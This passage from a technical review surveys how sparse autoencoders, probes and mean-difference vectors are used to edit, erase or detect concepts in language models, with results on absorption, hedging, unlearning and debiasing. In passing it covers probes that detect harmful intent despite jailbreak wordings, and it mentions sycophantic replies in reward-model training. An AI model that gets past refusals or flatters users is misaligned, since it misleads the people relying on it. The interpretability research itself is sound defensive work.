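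Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, found something similar with another kind of dictionary. They split token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, into sparse factors plus an error. They subtracted the factors related to a concept and kept the error. Subtracting more than the factors' measured contribution often erased the concept better than subtracting exactly that amount.

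### Does projecting out a probe direction work better?

Projecting out a probe direction doesn't use a dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error or threshold. In the example, projecting out $(1, 0)$ removes the concept completely. If the probe had learned $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead, projecting out that direction would leave $(3.6, -4.8)$, the same vector that remains after zeroing the latent. Part of the concept is left over because the edited direction doesn't match the concept's direction, whether the edited direction came from labels or a dictionary.

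Labels make the mismatch easier to detect and correct. A researcher can use them to train a new probe on the edited activations or to apply LEACE, which guarantees that linear predictors cannot recover the concept. Zeroing latents does not provide this guarantee.

Even LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of a concept. Suppose that after the edit, texts with the concept lie at +5 or −5 along some direction equally often, while all other texts lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor gains nothing from this coordinate, but squaring it identifies every text with the concept.

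The concept may also survive in parts of the model that the edit doesn't touch. Suslik and colleagues tried to erase 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method projected concept directions out of the weights of the feed-forward layers. These directions came from factorizing the layers' activations, not from a probe, but the operation is the same. The models still answered about 44% of multiple-choice questions about the concept correctly, against 25% for guessing. Editing the embeddings of a few concept-related tokens as well lowered this to 38% for Gemma and 29% for Llama.

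CRISP, a method that selects SAE latents and fine-tunes the model to suppress them, left accuracy at 33% and 37% without changing the embeddings. It did about the same damage to neighbouring topics as the projection. A dictionary can therefore be a good guide to what to remove, even if zeroing its latents wouldn't remove all of it. Fine-tuning can adjust the weights until the latents stay inactive, so it isn't limited to subtracting the decoder's output for those latents.

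### What is in the error?

Whether researchers keep the error matters because it can change a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small by replacing activations with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so it didn't come from errors building up across the text. It also didn't come from the reconstructions having smaller norms than the original activations.

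Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argue in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a uniformly random push mostly goes in directions that have little effect on the model. They instead pushed along the difference between two activations, either real ones or random ones with the same average and covariance as real ones. These pushes generally had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, though results varied at other layers.

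This result explains much of what was puzzling about the reconstruction error, but leaving the error out still isn't harmless. Doing so disturbs the model about as much as moving an activation the same distance along the difference between two activations, which is a mixture of things the model represents.

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the SAE error by fitting a linear map from each activation to its error. They fitted the map on about 150,000 activations from a Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 model and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Both figures would be near zero if the error were noise unrelated to the activation.

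The result suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. An edit that changes latents and keeps the reconstruction error couldn't change a concept in one of these subspaces, though a supervised vector could still represent it. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that probes trained on SAE reconstructions were weaker than those trained on the original activations.

Larger dictionaries seem unlikely to solve the whole problem. They made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear map could predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity. Engels and colleagues also tried a more powerful method of choosing which latents to activate, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. Leaving out the unpredictable part raised the model's loss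 roughly in proportion to its size.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces some of the error to a few tokens with enormous activations along one direction. The model uses this direction for attention sinks, the tokens that attention heads focus on by default. The paper reports that these activations take up much of an SAE's capacity. Its proposed repair removes the component along that direction, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back unchanged before the model continues. This reduced the error on the remaining content in every model tested, by between 0.8% and 33.9%.

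### Has better reconstruction led to better edits?

Ordinary SAE training treats reconstruction errors in all directions alike. End-to-end training also runs the rest of the model on the reconstruction and penalises changes in its predictions. This is expensive, so Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, proposed adding it only for the last 25 million tokens of training. The reconstruction loss becomes

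$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

where KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with $\hat h$ and with $h$, and $\alpha$ keeps the two terms equal in size. This short finetune removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss caused by the reconstructions. A very small adjustment to the SAE's weights, of rank 2, gave more than half of the benefit, which suggests that ordinary training leaves behind a simple and correctable flaw. McDougall and colleagues used the same kind of finetuning on a few of the Gemma 3 dictionaries.

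Finetuning had mixed effects on editing. It substantially improved the RAVEL scores of ReLU SAEs but made TopK SAEs somewhat worse at RAVEL and at unlearning. Karvonen suggests that the ReLU SAEs had more to gain because their reconstructions were poorer to begin with.

SAEs trained end to end from the start matched the finetuned ones on loss but scored notably lower on RAVEL. Apollo Research's two GPT-2 dictionaries, which did poorly in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, were also trained partly to preserve the model's output. One possible reason is that many different activations lead to the same predictions, so an SAE can preserve the output without preserving the information that an edit needs. Karvonen also points out that end-to-end training prevents the usual shuffling of activations, and that the lack of shuffling may harm the latents.

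When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 Small's activations along individual decoder directions, those from end-to-end SAEs affected the output no more than those from ordinary SAEs. They matched the SAEs by number of active latents, which may not be entirely fair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number.

Comparisons between other designs don't show a simple benefit from lower error either. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs led on RAVEL but reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. More active latents, however, tended to improve both reconstruction and RAVEL scores.

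*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison of six matched SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B. It tested how well the effects of changing individual latents predict the effect of changing several together. Across three tasks, the correlation between reconstruction error and mistakes in predicting the direction of the combined effect ranged from −0.11 to −0.01. If better reconstruction made these predictions more reliable, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

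Very poor reconstruction is still a warning sign. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAE latents to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On a set of bird photographs, steering reduced accuracy by 2.95% in one setting and 5.84% in another. The SAE's squared error on these photographs was nearly twice the error from always returning the average activation. The proposed safeguard measures the error for each image and skips the edit when the error is too high. The same check could work for language models and needs no labels.

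Below that level, the remaining error is a poor guide to whether the decoder directions are the right ones. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the decoder directions kept becoming more alike across dictionaries for over 1,000 further epochs. Early on, the dictionaries already reconstructed well but were no more alike than random dictionaries.

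Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error could therefore steer a model differently. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained with several random seeds, so a researcher could check whether a latent's direction and its effect on the model recur in another run.

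## What happens when the dictionary has no feature for the concept?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have no latent for the concept someone wants to edit. The concept may be too rare for the SAE to learn, or the SAE may split it among several latents. A more specific latent can activate in place of the concept's own latent in some cases, and a single latent can mix the concept with a related one. Makelov and colleagues also found, in the indirect-object task, that a slightly stronger concept can hide a weaker one.

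### Rare concepts

A rare concept adds little to an SAE's average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn it. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places, such as coffee shops or street intersections. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites this example, along with Templeton and colleagues' estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens might require a dictionary of a billion latents.

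Someone who wants to edit the model's knowledge of one coffee shop could only clamp the closest latent, perhaps the one for its neighbourhood. Clamping that latent would also affect the model's knowledge of everything else in the neighbourhood. Information specific to the coffee shop probably ends up in the reconstruction error, which the usual procedure adds back unchanged.

### Splitting and absorption

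Larger dictionaries often divide a broad concept into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents had one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Zeroing only the lower-case latent would not affect "Louise". This is easy to fix once someone has found both latents, but harder when the concept is split into ten or more pieces, as the order of names is in GPT-2 Small.

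Sometimes no general latent remains because it has split into narrower ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each narrow latent's decoder direction then includes the general punctuation direction, so amplifying the comma latent adds the general direction as well as the comma-specific one.

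In feature absorption, the dictionary has a latent for the general concept, but that latent is inactive on some examples of it. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which activates its own latent instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for an initial S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. After the team removed that direction from the "short" latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

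The sparsity penalty can cause an SAE to merge a concept into a more specific latent. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is $p + c$. An SAE can reconstruct it with two latents, each at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. It can also use one latent with decoder direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only about 1.41.

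Editing the S latent then gives the wrong result on "short". Zeroing the latent removes $p$ from most S words, but the latent is already at zero on "short", so $p$ stays there. Clamping it to 1 leaves the other S words unchanged and gives "short" a second copy of $p$. Zeroing the "short" latent removes the information about the initial letter along with the information about the word. Karvonen and colleagues also observed partial absorption, in which the general latent stays weakly active and the specific one supplies the rest.

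These gaps are easy to miss because people name a latent by looking at the passages where it is active. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. No SAE matched a linear probe at detecting first letters.

### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a latent will mix correlated concepts if the dictionary is too small to hold them all.

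Suppose an SAE has a single latent and the data contain two perpendicular concepts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, where $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$. Write the latent's direction as $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. Let $q_1$ be the probability that $f_1$ occurs alone and $q_{12}$ the probability that both occur. Minimising the squared error means maximising the average squared component along the latent:

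$$q_1\cos^2\theta + q_{12}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2, \qquad \text{which is largest when } \tan 2\theta = \frac{2q_{12}}{q_1}$$

The best angle is zero only if the concepts never occur together. In one toy experiment, $q_1$ was 0.2 and $q_{12}$ was 0.05. The formula gives an angle of about 13 degrees, or 0.24 units of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$. The trained SAE had learned a mixture of about a quarter of a unit of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$.

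Steering with this latent pushes the model towards $f_2$ on every input, even where $f_2$ would not normally occur. If the two concepts tend to exclude each other, the latent includes a negative amount of $f_2$, so steering with it suppresses $f_2$.

The team also looked for hedging in a real model by adding one latent to an 8,192-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B and continuing to train the SAE. The new latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component along this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets, so it had apparently been representing part of the style-sheet concept. Hedging was much weaker in wider dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents.

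### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

A small group of latents might still capture a concept that no single latent does. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, regardless of whether the model would refuse them.

The researchers trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and held out another 1,014 of the same kind. A shifted test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and included harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It also contained new kinds of jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and new kinds of harmless tasks built around harmful-looking text.

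A linear probe on the whole activation generalised better than a few latents did. The team had expected the reverse, since the probe has more freedom to exploit accidental differences between the training prompts. The probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and held-out prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Five or more latents came close to the probe, and about 20 fitted the training prompts and worked on similar ones, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set.

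One possible cause was that the SAEs' training text contained no real conversations with the model. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap to the probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better, and adding the classifier's own prompts to the finetuning text made no clear difference.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, so the probes could draw on every latent. On similar prompts, these scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on the shifted set they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after chat finetuning. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that generalised.

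Smith and colleagues offer four explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model treats as basic, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail. It could also be a vague concept that depends on the labellers' values, though it is then surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.
- The model may have suitable basic concepts that the SAE learned in a distorted form.
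- The dictionary may lack some of the directions altogether.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the prompts as well as it represents real signs of harm, so that a sparse classifier has no reason to prefer the real signs. The team had, however, already used SAEs to clean such patterns out of the data.

They guess that several of these explanations are true. The drop in performance on reconstructions and the gain from chat data both suggest that the dictionary misses or distorts some directions, but the model may still have no basic concept of harmful intent. A linear probe can add up many weak signs, such as violence or profanity, even if the model never combines them. Steering with such a probe would shift all of those signs at once.

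The study covers detection, which AXBENCH found to be a poor guide to steering, so it doesn't rule out a latent that strongly affects refusals. Its results are more of a problem for conditional edits, which are applied only when a latent detects the concept. After this study and other negative results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

### How much do dictionaries recover?

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some directions were active far more often than others. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

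Three of the four sparse autoencoder designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality didn't reflect this difference. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. But rarity isn't the only obstacle, because when every direction was equally common, BatchTopK recovered only three out of 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

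Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with SAEs whose weights were partly random. One version froze its random decoder directions, and another froze its random encoder directions. A third trained its decoder directions but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with about 160 active latents per token.

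| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the version with limited adjustment matched the trained SAE on RAVEL. The random decoder scored 0.55, close to the score of about 0.5 for doing nothing. The limited version is also only partly random, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a learned part of length 0.6, which can point almost anywhere in 2,304 dimensions.

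Even so, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 when the limit was raised to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of only about 0.31. A good RAVEL score is therefore not enough for someone who plans to clamp a single latent, and they have to test that latent.

### Different runs find different latents

Whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept can also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, while those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30%.

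In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Failing to find a latent for a concept in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones.

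*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a less worrying pattern in 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents recurred either almost always or almost never. The study used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose did and compared only decoder directions, which may explain some of the higher overlap.

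Removing the unstable latents barely changed the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable latents to allow for their lower activity. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace. An edit that combines several of them might therefore carry over to another dictionary, even though an edit to one latent would not.

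Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs. It probably does little for rare concepts, because the unstable latents it discards tend to be less active.

### Would a wider dictionary help?

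More latents leave room for rarer concepts and reduce hedging, but they also cost more to train and, in Gemma Scope, came with more absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the general latents should come back if the dictionary keeps growing. Their theory assumes that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and features are ranked from most to least common, a well-trained dictionary of $m$ latents recovers it whenever

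$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. A feature is thus safe if it is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. The guarantee grows slowly. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary needs 16 times as many latents to guarantee four times as many features, though simulations recovered many more than the guarantee.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. The best latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could have as many active latents as the largest, so overly strict sparsity may cause much of the splitting.

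This doesn't directly contradict the absorption results, which compared only two widths of Gemma Scope. It also promises less for editing than for detection. When a specific concept $j$ always implies a general concept $i$, with strengths $z$ and directions $a$, an SAE can rebuild the activation in more than one way:

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the latents on the right are active on exactly the same texts as those on the left. But amplifying the specific latent on the right also subtracts some of the general concept. The theory can't rule this out, and Peng and colleagues didn't test steering.

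### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to keep general latents intact. It nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to rebuild the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. (The full loss also has a small auxiliary term.) If the "starts with S" latent is among the first and the "short" latent comes later, the small dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the later latent. Training therefore favors keeping the "starts with S" latent active on "short".

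Bussmann and colleagues saw the problem in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words and names, including "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. On artificial data, a Matryoshka SAE kept the general latents active where an ordinary SAE did not. Its reconstruction is slightly worse, and it takes modestly longer to train.

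Matryoshka SAEs also bring back hedging, because their inner dictionaries are small. Absorption makes a general latent respond less to specific cases and hedging makes it respond more, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 made the effects nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, reduced weights improved several benchmark scores, including TPP, which Chanin later recommended abandoning. Matryoshka SAEs also don't solve the problem of rare concepts, since they were among the designs that recovered only 7% to 9% of directions in the synthetic test.

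### Training on one domain

For a rare concept, changing the SAE's training text may take less compute than enlarging the dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues start with a few examples from a domain, retrieve similar passages from the model's training data and finetune an existing SAE on them. They tested this on SHIFT's task of removing the influence of gender on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. Five biographies were enough to retrieve eight million tokens of training text.

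They also cut the general SAEs from 32,768 latents to 4,096, to imitate a dictionary that lacks the necessary latents. In the table, the worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. All figures are percentages, and 50% for gender means the classifier's output no longer reveals gender.

| Dictionary used for the edit | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
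| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| General, finetuned | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| Cut down | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Cut down, finetuned | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |

Finetuning the dictionary helped most when latents were missing. Retraining the classifier after the edit raised worst-group accuracy to 89.0% with the full general dictionary, almost the same as the 89.5% with the finetuned one. With the cut-down dictionaries, accuracy after retraining was still only 57.1% for the general one, against 88.5% for the finetuned one. The base model was the very small Pythia-70M, and the team still needed labelled biographies to choose which latents to remove.

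If the method starts from unrepresentative examples, the SAE may miss the concept or learn a biased version of it. In a test on physics texts, training repeatedly on the examples themselves made the SAE worse on a different kind of physics text. The method also requires knowing the domain in advance. Google DeepMind's chat finetuning, a broader version of the same remedy, closed only half of the gap.

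### Computing a vector instead

Someone who already knows the domain and has labelled examples can use a supervised vector instead of the dictionary. The linear probe for harmful intent worked almost perfectly without any latent for the concept, and a difference of means requires only two averages. But someone has to think of the concept first, so a supervised vector can't replace an SAE for discovering unknown concepts. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery, even if they are less effective for acting on known concepts.

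A supervised vector can also mix concepts, as a hedged latent does. In the toy example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the second concept appears in a fifth of the cases where the first does, and never without it. The difference of means is therefore $f_1 + 0.2 f_2$, which contains only slightly less $f_2$ than the SAE's mixture of about 0.24. But a researcher who has noticed $f_2$ can correct the vector with a few more labels, by leaving out the positive examples that contain $f_2$. The difference of means is then exactly $f_1$.

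## What happens when the labels miss or confuse the concept?

Leaving out positive examples that contain a second concept works only if someone has noticed that concept, and often nobody has. Labels can also be few or wrong, and a concept nobody thought of has no labels at all. Some of these failures harm an edit much more than others.

### How label errors change a vector

Suppose a concept adds a vector $a$ to an activation, and a researcher estimates $a$ with a difference of means. With few examples, the main problem is random error. If unrelated variation in the activations has a total variance of $V$, and each class has $n$ examples, the error has an average squared length of $2V/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If the squared length of $a$ is $V/10$, twenty examples per class give an error about as long as $a$.

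Random mistakes in the labels are fairly harmless. If 10% of the texts in each class belong in the other, the difference of means is $0.9a - 0.1a = 0.8a$. This is shorter than $a$ but points the same way, so a higher steering strength makes up for it.

A confounding trait, which tends to occur with the concept, turns the vector. Suppose that all positives contain the concept and no negatives do, but a trait with direction $b$ appears in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. If $m$ is the average of everything else, the difference of means is

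$$(m + a + 0.9b) - (m + 0.1b) = a + 0.8b$$

Every edit with this vector shifts the trait by 0.8 units for each unit it shifts the concept. Collecting more examples of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong vector.

Projecting out a vector that mixes the concept with a trait also damages the trait. If the concept direction $a$ and the trait direction $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1, projecting out $a + 0.8b$ from a text that has the trait but not the concept turns $b$ into $-0.49a + 0.61b$. The edit removes over a third of the trait and pushes the text away from a concept it never contained. LEACE has the same weakness, since it guarantees only that linear predictors can't recover the label, and this label follows both the concept and the trait.

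A partial confound distorts a probe somewhat less, because the trait varies within each class and so predicts the label less reliably than the concept does. Suppose the activations also contain noise with a variance of 0.09 in every direction. The trait's variation within each class adds $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ along $b$, and the earlier formula for the best linear reader then gives a direction of $a + 0.4b$. Converting this reader into its pattern is usually the right step before steering, but here it brings back $a + 0.8b$, so the probe's own weights would make the cleaner edit. If the trait appears in every positive example and no negative one, both methods give $a + b$.

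### What balanced and paired examples repair

A researcher who knows about the trait can label it too. They compute the difference between the positive and negative means separately for texts with the trait and texts without it, then average the two differences. The trait cancels out of both, leaving $a$. But with 100 positives and 100 negatives, only ten positives lack the trait and only ten negatives have it, so the corrected vector is about as noisy as one computed from 36 positives and 36 negatives in which the trait is equally common.

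Paired examples can also cancel traits that nobody has thought of. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, the probe used activations on identical words, so differences in wording at those tokens couldn't affect the vector. Pairs are hard to construct when changing the concept also changes other traits, which was part of the problem with labels in the regular-expression study.

Balancing requires at least a few examples that break the pattern. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, the profession and gender labels are identical, and no calculation on the labels can separate the two concepts.

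### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created this situation deliberately. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations for biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Their method, SHIFT, removes the classifier's reliance on gender without using any biography that breaks the pattern. It has four steps:

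1. **Find the latents that matter.** For each latent $f$, they estimate how much zeroing it would change the classifier's error $m$ on a biography $x$, which is $m(x \mid z_f = 0) - m(x)$. To avoid running the model separately for every latent, they use gradients at ten points between the latent's actual value and zero. This gave 67 latents, from SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers.
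2. **Judge each latent.** A person looks at the passages that activate the latent most strongly and the words it affects most, then decides whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.
3. **Zero the irrelevant latents.**
4. **Retrain the classifier, if necessary,** on the same confounded biographies with those latents still at zero.

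The table gives percentages on the balanced set, and 50% is again the ideal score for gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
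| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The unedited classifier was much better at identifying gender than profession. After SHIFT and retraining, it was as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on the confounded biographies helped because SHIFT had removed most of the gender information from the activations, so the classifier had to rely on what remained.

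Like SHIFT, the concept bottleneck probe needs no balanced data. It classifies each text only by how closely the model's representation matches a set of concept vectors, and it did less well than SHIFT. Marks and colleagues chose the 55 neurons using gender labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT didn't have, yet the neurons did far worse. They gave up on having a person judge the neurons because almost none were interpretable.

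This is the clearest case of latents making possible what the available labels could not. SHIFT still depends on human judgement, but a person judges 67 latents instead of labelling biographies, and doesn't need to know beforehand that gender is the problem. The later experiments by Muhamed and colleagues don't test this advantage, because they used gender labels from the balanced set to choose latents.

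### Would deleting words have worked?

The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler remedy, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the confounded biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset and train an ordinary classifier on layer 1 of the same model. This classifier was 93.7% accurate on the balanced set and 89.2% accurate on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining.

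The choice of layer affected this comparison. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues trained their classifier, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. Someone with only confounded biographies would have trouble telling which layer was better, because a classifier can do well on them using either gender or profession.

The post's results also show that much of what SHIFT did was close to deleting words. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to the SAE on the token embeddings, before the first layer, where a latent can respond only to individual tokens. Zeroing just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Zeroing the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group. Those 45 also helped a good deal, but they may have responded to traces of the same words in later layers.

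Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the confound, so SHIFT keeps its advantage when nobody has noticed the problem. But the result doesn't show whether SHIFT would work on a confound with no distinctive vocabulary. The post suggests testing it on reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, to see whether it can separate correct answers from sycophantic ones.

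Shan and Mueller report a somewhat harder case in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They wanted to stop Gemma-2-9B from associating professions with race and gender while keeping its ability to recognise demographic groups. Zeroing latents chosen for their estimated effect on the output reduced these stereotypes and preserved accuracy on name recognition. Deleting words wouldn't achieve this, because the model has to keep recognising the same cues.

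### Do latents help when labels are few or wrong?

If SAEs have already separated a model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few latents should need fewer labels than one that uses the whole activation, and random labeling errors should reduce its accuracy less. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, covering subjects from grammar to whether a headline appeared on the front page.

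The activations came from the last token of each text, mainly at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE classifier was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. The five baselines used the raw activations: ordinary logistic regression, regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

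Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a researcher's options would lead to better choices. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE classifiers as well. This avoids the bias towards SAEs that would come from trying many of them and reporting the best test score.

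With plenty of balanced data, validation favoured an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They then made the labels worse:

- **Scarce labels.** They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.
- **Imbalanced labels.** They varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%.
- **Noisy labels.** They flipped up to half of the labels at random. The validation labels were no longer reliable for choosing a method, so they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.
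- **Shifted data.** On eight datasets, they tested the classifiers on a different kind of text, such as a translation, again comparing one SAE classifier with logistic regression.

SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. On shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent scored an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. The latent didn't activate on the French phrase.

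Kantamneni and colleagues also automated SHIFT's human judgement on three of the shifted tasks. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lower-ranked ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents weren't the main problem. In the "living room" case, even the right latent didn't generalize.

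An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset. The study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to use every token too.

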